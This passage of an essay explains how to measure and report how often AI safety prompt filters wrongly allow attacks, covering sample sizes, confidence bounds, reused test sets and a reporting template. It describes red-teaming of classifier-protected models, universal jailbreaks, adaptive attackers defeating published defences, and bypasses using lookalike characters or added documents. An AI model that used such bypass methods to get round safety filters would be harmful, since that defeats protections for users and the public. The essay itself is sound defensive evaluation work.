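A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and adding more usually made little difference. Irrelevant passages also had an effect. Randomly chosen ones made some filters more stable and others less stable.

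She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that filters often block by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time most of the changes were corrections. The most likely explanation is that encyclopedia text makes the whole prompt look safer, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five filters, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. Giving the larger gpt-oss model more time to reason reduced its rate of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point.

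A zero therefore applies only to prompts in the form that the tester used. Suppose the company's filter blocks every fictional-framing attack sent alone but allows 7.3% of them when the application adds documents. The 40 prompts in category C would produce no false allows in the original test and about three with documents added. The upper bound of 7.2% would still be correct for the prompts sent alone, but it would not cover the prompts with documents that the filter receives in use.

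The company could avoid this problem by running the filter on the user's request before adding any documents. It would then need a separate check for instructions hidden in the documents.

### Human attackers and hours of effort

None of these tests lets an attacker learn from a failed attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of twelve published defences, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

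Developers can test for attacks outside the corpus by paying people to break a system, which is called red-teaming. These tests usually measure how many weaknesses people find for a given amount of effort, rather than the share of prompts allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such tests, on systems that protect Anthropic's Claude models. These systems read the model's answers as well as the user's prompts, so the results don't measure a prompt filter alone.

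Participants tried to find one strategy that would make the model answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest reward was $35,000. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

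Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, made about 198,000 queries, and found one high-risk vulnerability. The table compares the system with three earlier ones.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Discoveries per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier for prompts and answers | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
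| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Newest system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last column gives discoveries per thousand queries, not a percentage, so 0.0051 means about five discoveries per million queries. This rate also differs from a false-allow rate, because someone may send thousands of queries while developing a strategy, and many of those may get partial answers without counting as a discovery. Once the strategy exists, its inventor can use it repeatedly, and its success rate could then be high.

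The differences between the systems are also less certain than the four decimal places imply. The newest system and the previous generation had 14 discoveries between them. If their true discovery rates were equal, the newest system would still have had about a 15% chance of accounting for at most one. The evidence for its advantage over the two-stage system is even weaker, because the same calculation gives about 52%.

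For the last two systems, the organisers also replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples made red-teaming more efficient, which could make the newer systems look worse by comparison. Some other changes could have had the opposite effect.

Attackers found one vulnerability in 1,736 hours, and the person who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. The rest of the total includes the time spent by everyone who failed. Skilled attackers may therefore need much less time than the average of one discovery per 1,736 hours suggests, particularly if they can build on other people's work.

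Anthropic reports that no participant has "yet" found a universal jailbreak for the newest system, meaning a single strategy that gets answers to all eight test questions at the required level of detail. This doesn't rule out that some participants got harmful answers. The paper also defines the term more broadly, as a jailbreak that consistently works on most questions in a subject. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it arguably meets the broader definition.

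The rule of three also gives an upper bound on the rate behind this zero. If discoveries were equally likely in every hour of work, the bound would be 3 in 1,736 hours, or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. At that rate, a group that worked for 5,000 hours could expect to find eight or nine. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that, and the bound applies only to people with similar skills, tools and incentives.

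The two-stage system shows why the last condition matters. Participants in the reward programme found no strategy that got that system to answer all eight questions either. But Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

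## Planning and reporting a measurement

A company that wants to claim a low false-allow rate should choose the rate before it writes any prompts, because the rate determines how many prompts it needs. If p is the rate it wants to rule out, the number of independent prompts that must all be blocked is:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

This is the exact formula for a result with no misses, solved for n. A plan can also allow for one or two misses, but it then needs a larger sample.

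| Claim (95% confidence) | Prompts needed, no misses | Prompts needed, one miss allowed | Prompts needed, two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Rate at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Rate at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The plan that allows no misses needs the fewest prompts, but a good filter can easily fail it. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% is well below the 5% limit, yet it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 attacks. It passes the 93-prompt plan 76% of the time and the 124-prompt plan 87% of the time.

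The company has to pick one of these plans in advance. Suppose it runs 59 prompts, sees one miss, runs 34 more without a miss, and claims a miss rate below 5% because the table allows one miss in 93. This gives the filter two chances to pass, so a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would pass 7.5% of the time. The confidence in the claim is therefore below 95%.

Testing all eight categories in the example with 59 prompts each takes 472 prompts. That is enough only if the company plans to make a single claim, that every category is at or below 5%, and the filter blocks all 472 prompts. If the company instead plans to claim 5% or below for whichever categories have every prompt blocked, it needs the Bonferroni correction, which raises the number to 99 prompts per category, or 792 in total.

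Requiring a filter to block all 472 prompts is a strict test. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% in every category would pass less than 1% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail 38% of the time. Allowing one miss per category requires 744 prompts, but the filter with the 0.1% rate would then pass 97% of the time.

These numbers count independent prompts, so 59 means 59 seeds. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, similarly recommend recruiting as many volunteers as practicable, and only then collecting several attempts from each. They also warn that beyond some point, bias in who volunteers will matter more than the size of the test. A corpus has the same limit, since a thousand more seeds from the same two writers will not correct for what those writers never think of.

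### Dividing a limited budget

Suppose the company can test at most 240 independent prompts. The table shows three ways to divide them among the categories, with the upper bound for each category if the filter blocks every prompt. As before, the traffic forecast is 60% role-play, 30% instruction override and 10% everything else.

| Division | Prompts per category | Upper bound after a clean result |
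|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 in each | 9.5% in each |
| By expected traffic | 144 role-play, 72 instruction override, 4 in each of the others | 2.1%, 4.1% and 52.7% |
| By severity | 100 in the most dangerous category, 20 in each of the others | 3.0% and 13.9% |

Dividing by traffic gives the best estimate of how many attacks will get through overall, if the forecast is right and attackers don't react to the filter, but it leaves six categories almost untested. Equal division is the safer default, because an attacker can move to the weakest category. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers programs that mark possible abnormalities in medical images, similarly calls for enough cases from each important subgroup to give that subgroup its own confidence interval.

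Severity is a good reason not to give every category the same number of prompts, but it can require more prompts than anyone can write. If an unsafe release would be 100 times as harmful as a delay, Kaur's rule requires 915 clean results to decide between equally likely miss rates of 1% and 0.5%. It requires 9,204 if both rates are a tenth as high, and 92,097 if they are a hundredth as high. For a category where even a very rare miss would be catastrophic, the money is probably better spent on skilled attackers than on more prompts.

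Adding categories can also mean testing each one less thoroughly. In 2021 the FIDO Alliance cut the number of people in its biometric attack tests from 25 to 15 and raised the number of attack species in one group from 6 to 8. When people are counted rather than attempts, the smaller number raises the upper bound on the success rate of a species with no successful attacks from 11.3% to 18.1%. The extra species may well be worth the higher bound, since the bound for an untested species is 100%.

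### The rule of 30

The plans above suit a claim that the rate is below a ceiling. A company that already knows its filter misses some attacks may instead want to estimate the rate. Testers of fingerprint and face readers do this with the rule of 30. Mansfield and Wayman state that a tester who sees at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate. With 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the measured rate is 1.0% and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

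The rule follows from the fact that the standard deviation of a count of rare events is about its square root, which for 30 is 5.5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or about 9 errors, which is 30% of 30.

The rule is also part of the international standard for biometric testing. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), lists it in an annex on test size. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Iyer (2015) quotes the standard's requirement that the number of attempts exceed the number given by the rule of 3 or the rule of 30, "as appropriate".

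To use the rule, the tester divides 30 by the expected error rate. The company expects 2.5%, so it needs 1,200 prompts, five times its present corpus. Its six misses in 240 give a 90% interval of 1.1% to 4.9%, which is too wide to be much use for prediction. Measuring role-play alone, at 6.7%, would take 450 prompts. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because nobody would then know the size of the test in advance. A more precise estimate, within 10%, takes about 270 errors, or nearly 11,000 prompts for this filter.

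For a given rate, the rule of 30 requires ten times as many prompts as the rule of 3, so few companies will apply it to attacks. It is much more practical for false blocks. A company that expects to block 1% of harmless prompts needs 3,000 of them, which an ordinary day's traffic can supply.

Comparing two versions of a filter takes more prompts than testing one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each version, while 299 prompts with no misses are enough to show that one version's rate is at or below 1%.

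### When the corpus has already been used

Suppose the company adds its six missed prompts to a blocklist and reruns the same 240 prompts. The filter is certain to block all of them, however it treats new attacks, so the zero shows only that the repair worked on those six prompts. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% for 0 in 240, but if the blocklist matches only the exact wording, the filter still misses about 2.5% of new prompts. A filter with that miss rate has a 0.2% chance of blocking all of 240 new prompts.

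*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed for this kind of repair. The filter translates each prompt into English, scores it with classifiers, and compares it with an index of known attacks and known harmless prompts. In the main test it missed one of 24,145 attacks, a prompt in which lookalike characters replaced ordinary letters. The team has since added that prompt to the index.

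Rerunning the test now would presumably give 0 misses in 24,145. The exact upper bound would fall from 0.020% to 0.012%, even though the filter would not have been tested on any new attacks. The new index entry may catch close copies of the missed prompt, but Hasan and colleagues list the underlying weakness as unsolved because the filter still has no step that converts lookalike characters back into ordinary letters.

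The original figure is doubtful too. The team tuned the threshold on the same corpus, HarmBench-28K, and set aside 15% of it for testing. If the corpus has about 28,000 prompts, as its name suggests, the test set would have about 4,200 prompts, not 24,145. Many of the tested attacks may therefore have been in the training data. The reported recall of 99.97% would also mean about seven misses in 24,145 prompts, rather than one. On another set of 100 harmful prompts, the paper reports an attack success rate of 0.007%, but the smallest nonzero rate possible with 100 prompts is 1%. If no attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 3.0%.

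A corpus can become less reliable when a team reuses it to choose between versions of a filter, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team tests ten versions on the same 240 prompts and releases one that misses none. If every version has a true miss rate of 1.3%, each has a 4% chance of missing none. If their results were independent, at least one of the ten would miss none 36% of the time, and the upper bound of 1.2% calculated from its result would be too low. Versions of one filter tend to miss the same prompts, so the real chance would be lower than 36%, but it would still exceed 4% unless all ten gave identical results.

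### New prompts for new claims

A filter should be tested on a held-out set of prompts that its developers have not seen. Mansfield and Wayman require this when comparing biometric algorithms, though they allow testers to give developers sample data for tuning. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep held-out sets under controlled access, because developers eventually tune to any public set. Taking the prompts from new sources also helps, since Fomin's classifiers did much better on a random split of the datasets they were trained on than on a dataset left out entirely.

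A held-out set loses its value as developers learn from the results, and the whole set then has to be replaced. If the company replaced only the six prompts its filter missed and left the filter unchanged, it would have an 86% chance of a perfect score, because the filter already blocks the other 234. A company that releases several versions a year could write enough seeds for several tests at once, seal them in batches, and open one batch per release.

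The old corpus is still useful as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that worked. If the new version allows an attack that the old one blocked, the developers have found a real fault. If it blocks all 240 attacks, they can report that the filter still blocks everything in the corpus, without attaching an upper bound or calling the result a false-allow rate.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, give a small example of a test with its rules fixed in advance. They checked how often a fault detector raised false alarms about healthy components of a simulated system. Before the final run on new data, they froze the detector's settings and decided to accept an upper bound of 20% or less. The detector raised no false alarms for the 20 components, and they reported a bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different operating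 conditions gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but they based the safety claim on the 20 components, as planned.

### What a report should contain

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a clean result, to be completed separately for each category. It was designed for tests of language models, and about half of it applies directly to a filter:

- the category, and the threat it represents
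- the procedure, such as a fixed corpus or an adaptive attack
- the unit that counts as one trial
- the exact numbers of trials and failures, in the same unit
- the number of runs per prompt
- the correlation between related prompts, and the effective sample size
- the exact upper bound, and a second bound adjusted for that correlation
- how the test prompts compare with those expected in use
- results on reworded prompts and on families of attack left out of development
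- the claim that the result supports

Kaur wants the exact bound calculated from the actual counts and the adjusted bound calculated with a beta-binomial or similar model. For a category with no misses, the company can report the bound based on the number of seeds instead.

The number of runs matters when the filter is a language model whose verdicts vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied refusals by Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. Using three answers raised this to 95%. A report on such a filter should give the number of runs and state whether one "allow" was enough to count as a miss.

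Several other fields require a positive control to measure how well a test separates a safe system from an unsafe one. For Kaur, this control is a model known to have the dangerous capability. For a filter, the nearest equivalent may be a deliberately weakened version. If the weakened filter also blocks every prompt in a category, those prompts are too easy to show much about the real filter. Few companies will do this for every category, but it would be worth doing for the most dangerous ones.

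A report on a filter also needs the threshold and the false-block rate, which the template lacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends publishing false-positive rates on harmless prompts alongside results for each category of risk. It also recommends a separate report for each major way of deploying a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

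Whoever reports these numbers has to keep the experimental records behind them. The second version of *HoloAegis* (2026), a paper on a filter, replaced a table of results by domain because some of the numbers in the table could not be traced to experimental records.

### A report for one category

The company could publish the following about category C (fictional framing), assuming its 40 prompts are 8 seeds in 5 wordings each. Details not given earlier are invented.

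| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Version 3.2, with the settings used in the product |
| Category | Requests for prohibited help presented as part of a story |
| Result | 0 false allows in 40 prompts |
| Independent unit | 8 seeds, 5 wordings of each, one run per wording |
| Threshold | 0.50, fixed before the test using other prompts |
| False-block rate | 12 of 1,000 harmless prompts from ordinary traffic, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.6% to 2.1%) |
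| Outputs without a verdict | None; the product would block the prompt |
| Upper bound, 95% one-sided | 31.2%, counting seeds; 7.2% if wordings of one seed were independent |
| Choice of prompts | Two employees who had not seen the filter's training data wrote the seeds, and a language model reworded them; no prompts removed after the test |
| Earlier use of the prompts | None in training, tuning or previous tests |
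| Rest of the corpus | 6 false allows in 200 prompts, all in role-play and instruction override |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, prompts with documents added, conversations of several messages, attackers who revise a blocked prompt |
| Not supported | Any claim about all fictional-framing attacks, or about attacks outside the category |

The last row borrows an idea from Zhu and Chang, who list a forbidden inference beside each kind of result they report.

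An advertisement could report the same test as "0% bypass". That would accurately describe the 40 verdicts, but it would be just as accurate for 8 prompts or 8,000, for a filter that blocks half of all harmless prompts, or for a corpus that the developers had already used to repair the filter. A customer who read the full entry would know that the test's main weakness is its small number of seeds. If the filter also blocked 51 new seeds, the bound would fall to 5%.

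If the company has room for only two sentences, it could write: "The filter blocked all 40 fictional-framing prompts, which came from 8 independent seeds. At a threshold that blocks 1.2% of harmless prompts, the true false-allow rate could be as high as 31.2%."

### Cost, secrecy and competition

One objection is that this testing and reporting would take too many resources. Kaur replies that laboratories already have nearly everything the template requires when they run a test. Yet in nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none that described how far the trials depended on one another. Adding those numbers would take almost no work. Kaur's reply is less convincing about the testing itself, because a company with 8 seeds per category needs 51 more in each before it can claim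 an upper bound of 5%, though it could make a weaker claim instead.

A more serious worry is that attackers could use a list of untested languages and formats to decide where to start. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties for criticism and publish a version, which may be redacted. A filter company could publish the counts, the bounds, the false-block rate and the method of choosing prompts, and show the prompts and the detailed list of gaps only to auditors and large customers. Readers of the public version would then have to trust the auditor's judgement of the gaps. That seems acceptable for specific weaknesses, but not for the sample size, which is of little help to an attacker.

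Secrecy about untested languages also protects less than it appears to, because anyone with access to the product can try a prompt in Finnish. A filter is not necessarily weak in a language it hasn't been tested in. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly as new jailbreaks appear, so a company that finds a gap while writing its report can test and repair it before publishing.

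Competition may be the harder problem, because a company that publishes an upper bound of 31.2% will look worse than a rival that advertises "0% bypass" after testing five prompts. No single company can fix this by being more careful, but buyers could by asking every supplier for the same counts. GovAI recommends shared benchmarks partly to make results from different companies comparable.
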